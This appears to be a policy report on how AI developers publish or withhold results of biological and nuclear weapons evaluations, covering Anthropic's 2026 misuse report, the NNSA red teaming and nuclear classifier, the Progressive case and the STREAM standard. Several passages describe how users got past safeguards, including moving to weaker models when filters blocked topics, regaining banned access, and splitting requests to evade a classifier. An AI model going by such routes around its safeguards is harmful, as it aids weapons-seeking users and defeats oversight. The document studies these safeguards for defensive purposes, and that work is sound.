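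Withholding details can also hide mistakes. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they kept its genetic sequence out of public databases. According to Lewis and colleagues, when other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, their tests contradicted the original findings about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Withholding the sequence had made it harder for other scientists to discover that the threat was smaller than reported. Secrecy could likewise make it harder to discover that an AI developer has overstated or understated the risk from a model.

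### How far the comparison holds

The flu papers and AI evaluations are most alike in that their conclusions can be published without their methods. Even when it was most cautious, the board wanted the public to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, so that governments could prepare. A developer can likewise announce that its model gives significant help with known weapons without saying which steps it helps with. Both fields also need a confidential channel for the details. AI developers are better placed here than the flu researchers were, since they already share some material with evaluators and governments.

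The flu papers described how to make a particular virus, while most AI findings describe how useful a model is. Someone who learns that a model is useful still has to get past its safeguards and do the laboratory work. But a published way around the safeguards could be more harmful than instructions for making one virus, because the attacker could then keep asking the model questions.

AI developers can also reduce the hazard before they publish, by strengthening a filter or delaying a release, whereas nobody can patch a mutation. These measures do not work once anyone can download a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The case for publishing details is also weaker for AI than it was for flu. Flu laboratories around the world could look for the mutations, but few people outside the AI companies, evaluators and governments could do much with the exact laboratory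 step at which a model helped.

The scientists in the flu dispute wanted to publish, and an outside board reviewed their drafts and published its votes and the minority's reasons. AI developers usually decide for themselves what to publish, and they often benefit from withholding information. Their claims about hazards therefore need more outside scrutiny than the flu researchers' claims did, but so far they have mostly received less.

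### Which details would help an attacker?

A developer should normally publish a verdict that its model has crossed the threshold for help with known weapons. The verdict tells an attacker that the model may be worth trying, but an attacker could have guessed that about any leading model. It lets people checking the developer's judgment see whether the company followed its own policy and compare the verdict with those on similar models. If the model is already available with weak safeguards, it makes sense to delay publication until they are fixed, but not to withhold the verdict permanently. Publishing the number of experts who disagreed gives an attacker almost no additional help, though publishing their reasons might if they discuss particular steps.

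An aggregate score is even safer to publish. The averages Anthropic published for its planning trial contain no instructions. They are useful to someone checking the developer's judgment if the developer also explains the comparison group, the number of participants and the limit it set in advance. Publishing separate scores for each stage of making a weapon requires more care, because an attacker could use them to see where the model helps most.

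The risk of naming a pathogen depends on the pathogen. Everyone knows that smallpox is dangerous, so a developer reveals little by saying that it tested questions about smallpox. But if the model proved unexpectedly helpful with an obscure pathogen, the name alone could suggest a new option to an attacker. Most readers need to know only that the tests covered a sensible range of pathogens, and a description of the categories would usually be enough. A specialist reviewer needs the names to check the range.

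The case for secrecy is strongest for a troubleshooting step. Suppose participants in a trial kept failing at one point in a laboratory procedure until they used the model to find out what was wrong. This may be the hard-to-find know-how that Lewis and colleagues worry about. Attackers would learn from a published account where they are likely to fail, and perhaps how to recover, even if they never used the model. If the model also failed at that point, they would still learn which problem to take to a human expert. The public can do little with the technical details, but it needs to know how many serious failures occurred and whether the model overcame them. The developer can publish those facts and show the step itself to a qualified reviewer.

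Test questions vary more in how risky they are to publish. Many ask about textbook biology, while others describe a realistic problem whose answer would help an attacker. The Forum's suggestion of publishing one edited sample is reasonable, because it lets readers see roughly how difficult and relevant the questions are. But readers can't judge the quality of the rest from one question, so an outside specialist should see the full set. The answers are often more dangerous than the questions, and reviewers can judge much of a test's coverage without them.

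Details that are harmless alone can be dangerous when combined. A score for each stage, the name of a pathogen and a remark about common errors might together identify a promising route. Someone with biological expertise therefore has to check the whole report before publication, not only the sentences that look sensitive. The same person could also restore details that a colleague had removed out of unnecessary caution.

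### What Anthropic revealed in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, presents evidence of what people had tried to do with the company's models. It includes five cases of biological research that Anthropic considered potentially useful for weapons. Anthropic was not aware of any other private company that had publicly shared such evidence from its own platform.

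The first case began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity, at a military research institute. In the second, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In the third, a user had Claude draft a complete grant application about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The last two involved the computational design of venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes.

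Anthropic described mixed results in stopping this work, although news headlines said it had blocked it. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but in the chikungunya case the operator of the platform serving the researchers regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the research. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two weaker models, because filters on the stronger ones blocked the most dangerous subjects. Claude Opus 5 wrote the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour. The filter did little to hinder the toxin projects, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons.

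These admissions embarrass Anthropic, which makes them more credible, but they also support measures it favours, such as checking users' identities and keeping records of their activity. The five cases are not a representative sample. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

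Anthropic wrote that it was withholding the names of institutions and countries, and the specific biological agents and techniques. But it named chikungunya, avian influenza and orthopoxviruses, so it presumably meant details such as strains and mutations. It also explained why chikungunya might appeal to an attacker. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, though a small one because the virus is well known.

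Anthropic protected the researchers' identities because they were working scientists, it did not claim that they intended harm, and naming them could put them in danger. Its reason was not commercial or related to weapons. In the chikungunya case, it gave its findings to government authorities and the affected AI companies. This resembles the Forum's tiers, in which the public gets an outline and people who can act on the information get more detail.

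The omissions limit what outsiders can check. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher had received only limited help, mostly clerical, but it did not publish the conversations behind that estimate. Publishing them in full could have been dangerous. A short statement from an independent biologist who had read them would have carried little risk and given readers more than the company's word to rely on.

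Two experts who reviewed the report before its release took the cases seriously. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking help from AI.

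Both went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". Knowing which institutions and countries were involved would help readers judge whether Weber's description is fair, but Anthropic withheld these and other details.

Other reactions concerned who should make such decisions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objected to companies making judgments for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight" (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*). Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know that the most powerful American models are being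 reviewed for serious national security risks. A government could confirm which models it has reviewed without revealing anything about a pathogen.

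## Nuclear risk: findings that the law keeps classified

A company that tests its model for biological risk usually decides what is too dangerous to publish. For nuclear weapons, US law takes much of that decision away. The government can forbid the company to publish a finding and can also withhold the finding from the company.

### What Restricted Data covers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of secrets unlike any other in American law, and the 1954 act that replaced it kept the category. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines it as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government declassifies or removes it.

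Most other classified information in the United States is secret because an official decided, under a presidential order, that it needed protection. Information that meets the definition of Restricted Data is secret without any such decision, no matter who produced it. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified". In principle, a physicist with no security clearance or government contract could work out a weapon design at home and have no right to tell anyone.

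The department's current rules soften this a good deal. They appear as *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The department presumes that new information within the definition is classified until its Director of Classification rules on it. The director considers whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would significantly help another country or a terrorist group, and whether the public would benefit from seeing it. The director cannot classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify information that a private person has produced, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce that it has classified information, but not what the information was.

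The rules also presume that basic science, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified, while detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making the material are classified. They bar officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine. The magazine had commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance and only a few undergraduate science courses, to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons industry. Over six months he used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons facilities to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked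 it to check the technical details.

The department replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government went to court. The magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent person could find the same facts. The government replied that some of them had never been public, and that even public facts could become secret once someone selected and combined them in a dangerous way.

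In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren (1979) sided with the government and barred publication of the disputed passages. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and he gave weight to the skill it had taken to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches to building a hydrogen bomb, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide because such a bomb requires a large industrial base. He saw "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" in order to debate nuclear policy. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom, but wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear war.

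Warren had first proposed that the two sides use a mediation panel, an idea suggested by the Federation of American Scientists. Two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a senior lawyer would get security clearances, read the article and try to negotiate the deletions. The two sides did not agree to this. The magazine's editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign away their right to publish. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell the editors what they had heard in the closed hearing.

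The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter included a bomb design he had worked out from public sources. The government dropped its case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November.

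The appeal court therefore never decided whether the government may classify an idea that a private person has worked out alone. Congress was still examining the question a year later. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) has a chapter on Restricted Data and an appendix on the "born-classified" concept. A preliminary ruling by one trial judge is a weak precedent, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to count on winning a similar case.

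The government also revealed information by suing. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that officials' sworn statements had tacitly confirmed that Morland's design was largely right, which nobody could have deduced from unclassified information. Under current rules, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm the accuracy of suspected secrets they find in the open literature, because their comments could add to the damage.

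### Why a developer cannot run the whole test itself

Testing an AI model raises the same difficulty, because grading an answer means confirming or denying it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can solve a design problem that has delayed real weapons programmes. The developer's staff have no reference answer, so they need a cleared scientist at a national laboratory who has one and can write a good question. But a well-chosen question may show which problems matter most, so the government may have to keep the question secret as well as the answer.

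If a scientist with a security clearance tells the developer that its model's answer is correct, the developer learns a piece of weapon design, or at least that something already on its servers is true. A list of scores for each question would reveal or confirm many such facts. The developer may therefore be unable to write the test, read the full result or publish it.

The model's answers could cause legal trouble even if nobody graded them. The department's rules apply to any person, including a corporation, who generates information that may be Restricted Data. A model that combined public physics into a correct, unpublished design would have done much what Morland did. It is unclear how a court would treat a text that no human wrote, but a cautious company would rather run such a test on a computer system approved for classified information.

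The law less clearly requires silence about a general conclusion such as "The model gave no significant help beyond what is in textbooks," which contains nothing about how to design a weapon or make its material. Officials would have more reason to withhold an alarming conclusion, particularly one that named the step at which the model helped. They could also classify a conclusion under the presidential order that covers other national security information. But Restricted Data law alone explains the secrecy of questions and detailed scores much better than it explains the lack of any public conclusion.

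### The tests of Claude

Anthropic got around the problem by letting the government do the testing. The tests began in April 2024, two months into the company's partnership with the NNSA. The NNSA worked with Claude in a Top Secret environment, where its experts could ask classified questions without sending them to Anthropic's ordinary servers. The experts were red teaming Claude, which means they were trying to make it fail, in this case by giving information useful for a nuclear weapon.

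Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first made the programme public in November 2024. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a leading AI model in a Top Secret environment before. It had used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, the cloud computing company, to prepare Claude for government use. The NNSA had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and would continue testing the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet until February 2025.

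Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, so the public was using it while the NNSA was still testing it. Anything the agency found after the release could lead to better safeguards or a withdrawal, but it could not inform the decision to release the model.

Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing the sensitivity of the work. It told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, called it "a national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Neither she nor the company said whether Claude had produced such outputs.

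The project then moved from testing the model to monitoring its users. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier built with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. Like the classifiers that monitor for biological weapons, it filters conversations, sorting those about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign. It is meant to flag a request for help with a bomb but let through a student's question about reactors. Anthropic was already running it on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

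### How synthetic prompts kept both sides' secrets

The NNSA and Anthropic could not share everything they knew, because the NNSA had to keep some of its information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic described working together within these limits as harder than the technical work.

The NNSA drew on its year of red teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic turned the list into a filter. The company then generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some concerning and some benign, from examples the NNSA supplied, and ran them through the filter. The NNSA checked whether the filter's scores matched the correct labels for the prompts. Anthropic made changes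 in response, and the two repeated the process.

This let a government expert correct the filter without explaining the secret reason for a correction or reading any real conversations. The arrangement is sensible and might work in other fields where one side has secret knowledge and the other has private data.

If the NNSA knows of a warning sign so sensitive that even naming it would reveal something about weapon design, the agency would have to leave it off the list and out of the example prompts. The filter might then miss conversations containing that sign, and the test would not detect the failure because none of the artificial prompts would contain it. Only people with access to the classified findings could say whether this gap exists and how large it is.

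### What the published figures show

In preliminary testing, the filter caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

Anthropic did not publish how many of these were benign, but the percentages give a good estimate. Call the benign share *b*. The filter got all of the benign prompts right and 94.8% of the others, so 0.948 × (1 − *b*) + *b* = 0.962. This makes *b* about 0.27. With 300 prompts, the results would have looked roughly like this:

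| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Benign prompts | 0 | 81 | 81 |

Because the published percentages are rounded, the number of benign prompts could be between about 76 and 86, or slightly more if there were well over 300 prompts in total.

A perfect record on about 80 benign prompts is encouraging but does not show that false alarms are rare. A filter that wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless conversations would still have a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3.7%, or 1 in 27. A filter with that rate would get a perfect score only one time in twenty.

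False-positive rates matter because harmless conversations far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose people have a million harmless conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and 100 concerning ones. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations and 95 of the concerning ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. Even at 0.1%, false alarms would outnumber real ones by about ten to one. Anthropic can handle these false alarms if it only reviews flagged conversations, but automatic blocking would annoy many students and engineers.

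The calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the test prompts, but Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising". When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the filter wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The false-positive rate in real use is therefore not zero, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of it. The company had written that the test suggested the filter "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions", but about 80 artificial prompts were not enough to support that conclusion.

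The detection rate is also uncertain because it was measured on only about 219 concerning prompts. The true rate for such prompts could plausibly lie between 91% and 97%. The 5.2% that the filter missed are the more serious error for security, and are easy to mistake for false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first reported them as harmless conversations that the filter had labelled harmful, and later corrected the story. Someone hiding their intentions may also write very differently from Anthropic's artificial users, for example by splitting a request into innocent-looking parts.

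Anthropic's best evidence from real use is that the filter caught deliberately concerning prompts from the company's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than another laboratory test would be, because nobody had written the prompts with the filter in mind. But the red teamers were employees running routine tests, and Anthropic did not report how many of their prompts the filter missed.

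These figures measure how well the filter sorts conversations by subject and apparent purpose, not what the model can do. The filter could score 96% whether the model could explain only school physics or design a working bomb. A reader who sees "96% accuracy" in a headline about Claude and nuclear weapons might easily mistake it for a finding that the model is 96% safe. The year of red teaming examined the model itself, but Anthropic and the NNSA have withheld the results.

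### Two criticisms

In *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an October 2025 WIRED article, Gault (2025) asked whether the filter would work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the company's promise is largely for show. According to the institute's summary, she considers it "both a magic trick and security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the NNSA's failure to extract any would prove little, and a filter to guard them would be pointless.

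Her argument is strong against a claim that could be made about the tests, that Claude is safe because it did not reveal classified designs, since a model cannot recite a document it has never seen. It is weaker against the claim that a model might work something out for itself. Morland had no access to secret documents either, and the government thought he had come close enough to justify going to court. A model that is good at physics might repeat his work faster, and on other problems. The NNSA's unpublished results might show whether Claude could do so in 2024.

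A filter can also be useful when the model knows nothing secret, because someone who spends weeks asking Claude about bomb design is worth noticing even if every answer is wrong. Khlaaf's objection applies better to the list of indicators, which the NNSA developed by testing models from 2024 and early 2025. If those models were too weak to help a weapons builder, their conversations may reveal little about how someone would misuse a much stronger one. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the NNSA was still evaluating the company's models, so the agency may have revised the list since.

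Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, objected that Anthropic had not described the risk model behind the filter. Such a model identifies who might misuse Claude, what they already know and have, and which part of the work Claude would make easier. A terrorist group with stolen material and a government trying to enrich uranium in secret, for example, would need different kinds of help. Without a description of the risk model, outsiders cannot tell whether the filter is aimed at the right people.

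The need for secrecy only partly justifies withholding these judgments. The NNSA could not publish the details of a hard design step, but the Department of Energy's public rules already distinguish between help for terrorists and help for hostile countries, and they treat general descriptions of nuclear material production as unclassified. Anthropic could therefore say which kinds of user it is most worried about, and whether it is more concerned about design or material, without coming close to revealing classified information.

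The partners' public case for the project answers the critics only in part. The NNSA says that it has the expertise to judge these risks and that testing for them is urgent. That is a good reason to test, but it does not reveal what the tests found. Anthropic argues that reactors and weapons rely on the same physics, so a company needs expert help to permit one use and stop the other. It presents the filter as one of several safeguards and as a demonstration that companies and governments can work together on such problems. That is a reasonable defence of building the filter, but it does not address Khlaaf's point about what the red teaming proved or Stephenson's request for a risk model.

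### What the system cards tell readers

Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has about twelve pages on biological tests and one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. As with Opus 4, the company relied on the NNSA's tests and received only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic writes, "We do not publish the results of these evaluations".

The card does not give a reason for withholding even the high-level metrics. The NNSA has already removed the details it considers too sensitive to share with Anthropic. The metrics may still be classified, the NNSA may have asked Anthropic not to publish them, or Anthropic may prefer not to. The card could state the reason without revealing anything about weapons, and readers would then know whether to direct their questions to the agency or the company.

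Anthropic concluded in the card that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the higher of its older thresholds, which covered both nuclear and biological weapons. But it discussed only biological evidence and described the threshold in terms of state bioweapons programmes. Because the nuclear results are missing, readers cannot tell whether the NNSA's metrics supported this conclusion, complicated it or played no part in it.

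Secrecy also limited what Anthropic itself could judge. The company admitted it had a limited understanding of the attackers it was worried about and of how a model's abilities would translate into real danger, "partly because of information access restrictions". It was writing about biological weapons, where far more of the relevant science is public than in the nuclear field.

Anthropic's newer thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, do not cover nuclear weapons, so a model could be well below CB-2 and still ably assist a nuclear engineer with bad intentions.

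Other companies could adopt the filter without learning much more about their own models. Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum and hoped it would become a blueprint for any developer willing to work with the NNSA. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. But each developer's model has its own strengths, which the filter does not measure, so a company that copied it would still need cleared experts to test its model before making an informed judgment about nuclear risk.

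The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) recommends regular channels for sharing information between the government, AI developers, the national laboratories and outside experts. It draws on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, who were mostly concerned with the use of AI in nuclear command and decision-making. They noticed a similar gap in understanding there, with policymakers often unaware of what current models can do and developers often unaware of how nuclear operations work. Better channels would help a developer interpret the few metrics it receives, but they would help the public only if someone in the channel had permission to publish a conclusion. The 1979 proposal for a small panel with security clearances is one way to choose that person.

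## What a public report must contain for an outsider to check the judgment

Most biological tests of AI models involve nothing classified, so a developer can usually publish enough for outsiders to check its judgment, even if it has to leave out some dangerous details. Canadian government guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advises evaluators to state what a test is meant to inform and to document how they ran it. To check a weapons judgment, a reader has to be able to follow the reasoning from the threat the developer is worried about to its conclusion, including the test, the elicitation, the score, the comparison with people and the threshold.

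### From the threat to the conclusion

The September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a fairly complete chain from threat to conclusion for one test. The threat, as described in CB-1, is a novice making a known weapon. Anthropic reported a score of 58% on the virology questions with images, again using the expert average of 22.1% as its benchmark. It also explained that several scores on tests of this kind came from an earlier version of the model without refusals. It concluded from this and other evidence that the model may have crossed CB-1.

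If the developer does not say which threat it tested for, readers cannot tell what the score measures. A model that answers virology questions well might help a novice a great deal but a state laboratory's virologists very little. Readers also cannot tell which dangers the tests missed, such as chemical weapons or ways of spreading a pathogen.

A vague description of a test can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked them to pick one correct answer from a list. The test's designers later recommended a harder format, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that scores on the easier format had reached their ceiling.

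Elicitation can matter even more. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts at each task. Stein-Perlman (2025) uses this example in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* to show how much a reporting choice can change a result. The test did not involve weapons, but a biology score depends on the same choices.

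Scores also need a measure of uncertainty. Claude Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the virology test, but after Anthropic updated its software for the test, Mythos 5 led by 59% to 55%. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, but a reader who saw only one pair of scores might have. An average can also hide the worst case, because a model that usually fails may occasionally give a very dangerous answer.

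Without a comparison with people, it is hard to know whether a score is high. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, and readers could see only that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (The comparison was not perfect, since the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.)

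Unless the developer publishes its threshold and says when it was chosen, readers cannot rule out that the developer saw the score first and set the threshold just above it. Even a developer that publishes a threshold for every test has to explain which tests mattered most, because the results often conflict.

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025 McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned these requirements into a checklist. They came from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research group GovAI and Stanford, and they consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

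| Category | Criteria | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Who might misuse the model and how; which scores would rule the capability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version was tested; which safeguards were on; prompts, tools and computing limits |
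| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and what time and tools they had; or why there were none, and what replaces them |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence; what would have changed it; a forecast; time allowed for review; disagreements |

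Some criteria are alternatives (for example, a test has either human graders or an automated one), so at most 23 apply to any one test.

A grader gives a developer 0.5 points for meeting a criterion's minimum, 1 point for also giving the further details it requires, and 0 for missing the minimum. For disagreements, the minimum is to state whether any notable ones arose. Full credit also requires a short summary and an account of how the developer dealt with them. A developer that had none must say so explicitly and explain how it would have handled them. The imaginary developer that blacked out the dissent of two experts would get 0 on this criterion.

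The grader assesses each test separately on the first five categories and the whole report once on interpretation. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. This standard is strict, and some criteria matter more than others. Omitting the forecast for the next three to six months leaves a much smaller gap than failing to disclose whether the tested model was refusing to answer. Knowing which criteria a report fails is therefore more useful than knowing its total score.

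The information also has to be in the report itself. Anthropic refers readers of the Mythos 5.1 card to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of its tests for known weapons. Readers can look these up, but descriptions in earlier cards would earn no points under STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues want a single document so that no information gets lost across several documents.

#### Hazardous details

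Under STREAM, a developer can leave out hazardous details, or elicitation methods too sensitive to publish, without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the report includes a statement from that body about them. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers also let a smaller audience see such details, but under STREAM someone in that audience has to vouch for them publicly.

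McCaslin and colleagues give a fictional example of a redacted test question about how to enhance a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the characteristic to be enhanced blacked out. The sample answer is almost entirely black, but labels show that the redactions cover four protocol steps of about 600 words and three containment procedures of about 450 words. A note says the question is of roughly average difficulty for the test. This tells an attacker very little but still serves the main purpose of a sample question, because readers can see that the test demands a long laboratory protocol and not a one-word fact.

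#### What the standard leaves out

STREAM grades only how developers report their tests, so a developer could run a poor test, misread the result and still get a perfect score by describing both in full. McCaslin and colleagues designed it this way because a full description lets outside specialists find the flaws. They warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

The standard also excludes uplift trials and red teaming, partly for lack of time. This omission has become more serious because, as models approach the maximum scores on benchmarks, developers rely more on exercises with human participants, which are harder to describe and repeat. An appendix offers some preliminary advice from people who have run uplift trials. Many of them considered purely written exercises, such as Anthropic's planning trial for Opus 4, a highly dubious proxy for a real attack.

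### How three reports scored

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two people graded independently, then resolved any disagreements with a third person. Reed and colleagues sent the results to the companies for comment before finalizing them. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each report at least partly satisfied.

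| Report | Test | At least partly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Laboratory protocol questions | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests, on virology and weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 |

These counts are generous because they treat a half point the same as a full one. The three reports were also among the most detailed available at the time, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. On the other hand, all three came out before STREAM existed, and the graders had helped write the standard. They accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

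The companies could improve their reports by learning from each other. A developer that matched the best of the three reports on each criterion would have at least partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully. For instance, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for the virology test, and the other two companies gave the human scores. Much of this information takes only a sentence or two to report.

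None of the three reports met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. They lacked, among other things, sample questions, full details of elicitation, and a concrete account of what results would have changed the conclusion. The lack of sample questions matters most for private tests. For example, Anthropic described one such test for Opus 4 as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps of making them, and readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan an attack.

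Nobody appears to have published a STREAM grading of any later report. The closest thing is Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025), which describes side by side what eight developers tested. It notes, for example, that Anthropic ran its final tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, and tested for biological but not chemical risk. This helps readers compare coverage but does not grade the reporting criterion by criterion. The 2025 STREAM scores should not be treated as current, and Reed and colleagues themselves thought that reports were becoming more detailed.

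### Results with and without safeguards

A low score from a model with its safeguards on could mean that it knows nothing useful or only that it refused to answer. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued in March 2025 that developers should report results both before and after they apply safeguards, because the right decision depends on the combination:

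| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even for download | Probably safe for now, but later models will need better safeguards |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe on the developer's own service, with strong protection against theft | Unsafe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

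Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' underlying knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turn the questions into open-ended requests, and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

GPT-4o and o1 both showed 70–75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A reader with only the capability results would have treated the two models alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often as o1, but their accuracy was much lower, at 55% and 45%, which a reader with only the refusal results would have missed.

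The experiment illustrates the argument well but is weak evidence of how dangerous the four models were. A compliance rate of 10–15% on 39 requests is only four to six answers, and chemistry knowledge is a small part of making a weapon. The decision also depended on where Bowen and colleagues set the limit. OpenAI should not have released GPT-4o without stronger safeguards if 60% accuracy is too high, but all four models pass if 80% is acceptable.

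Few companies at the time reported results both with and without safeguards. Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 models without defining the term or reporting results for the released versions. Meta wrote one sentence on weapons for Llama 3.1, reporting that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities", and readers could not tell which version it had tested. OpenAI reported both kinds of result for o1.

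A report should include test results both with and without safeguards, even if a developer could argue from one set alone that the model is safe, because it either can't help or reliably refuses. Bowen and colleagues say that tests should also help people prepare for the next model and for the failure of a safeguard. For weapons, the results without safeguards are more important, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals or steal the model.

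Removing safeguards does not always reveal everything a model can do. In OpenAI's report on o1, the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, which led McCaslin and colleagues to suggest that training a model never to refuse may damage its performance. Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals for most of its red teaming, and thinks this version may have been worse than the released model at judging its own plans. Anthropic saw the same weaknesses in the released model, but said the possible difference modestly reduced its confidence. Readers can notice such damage if a report gives results for both versions.

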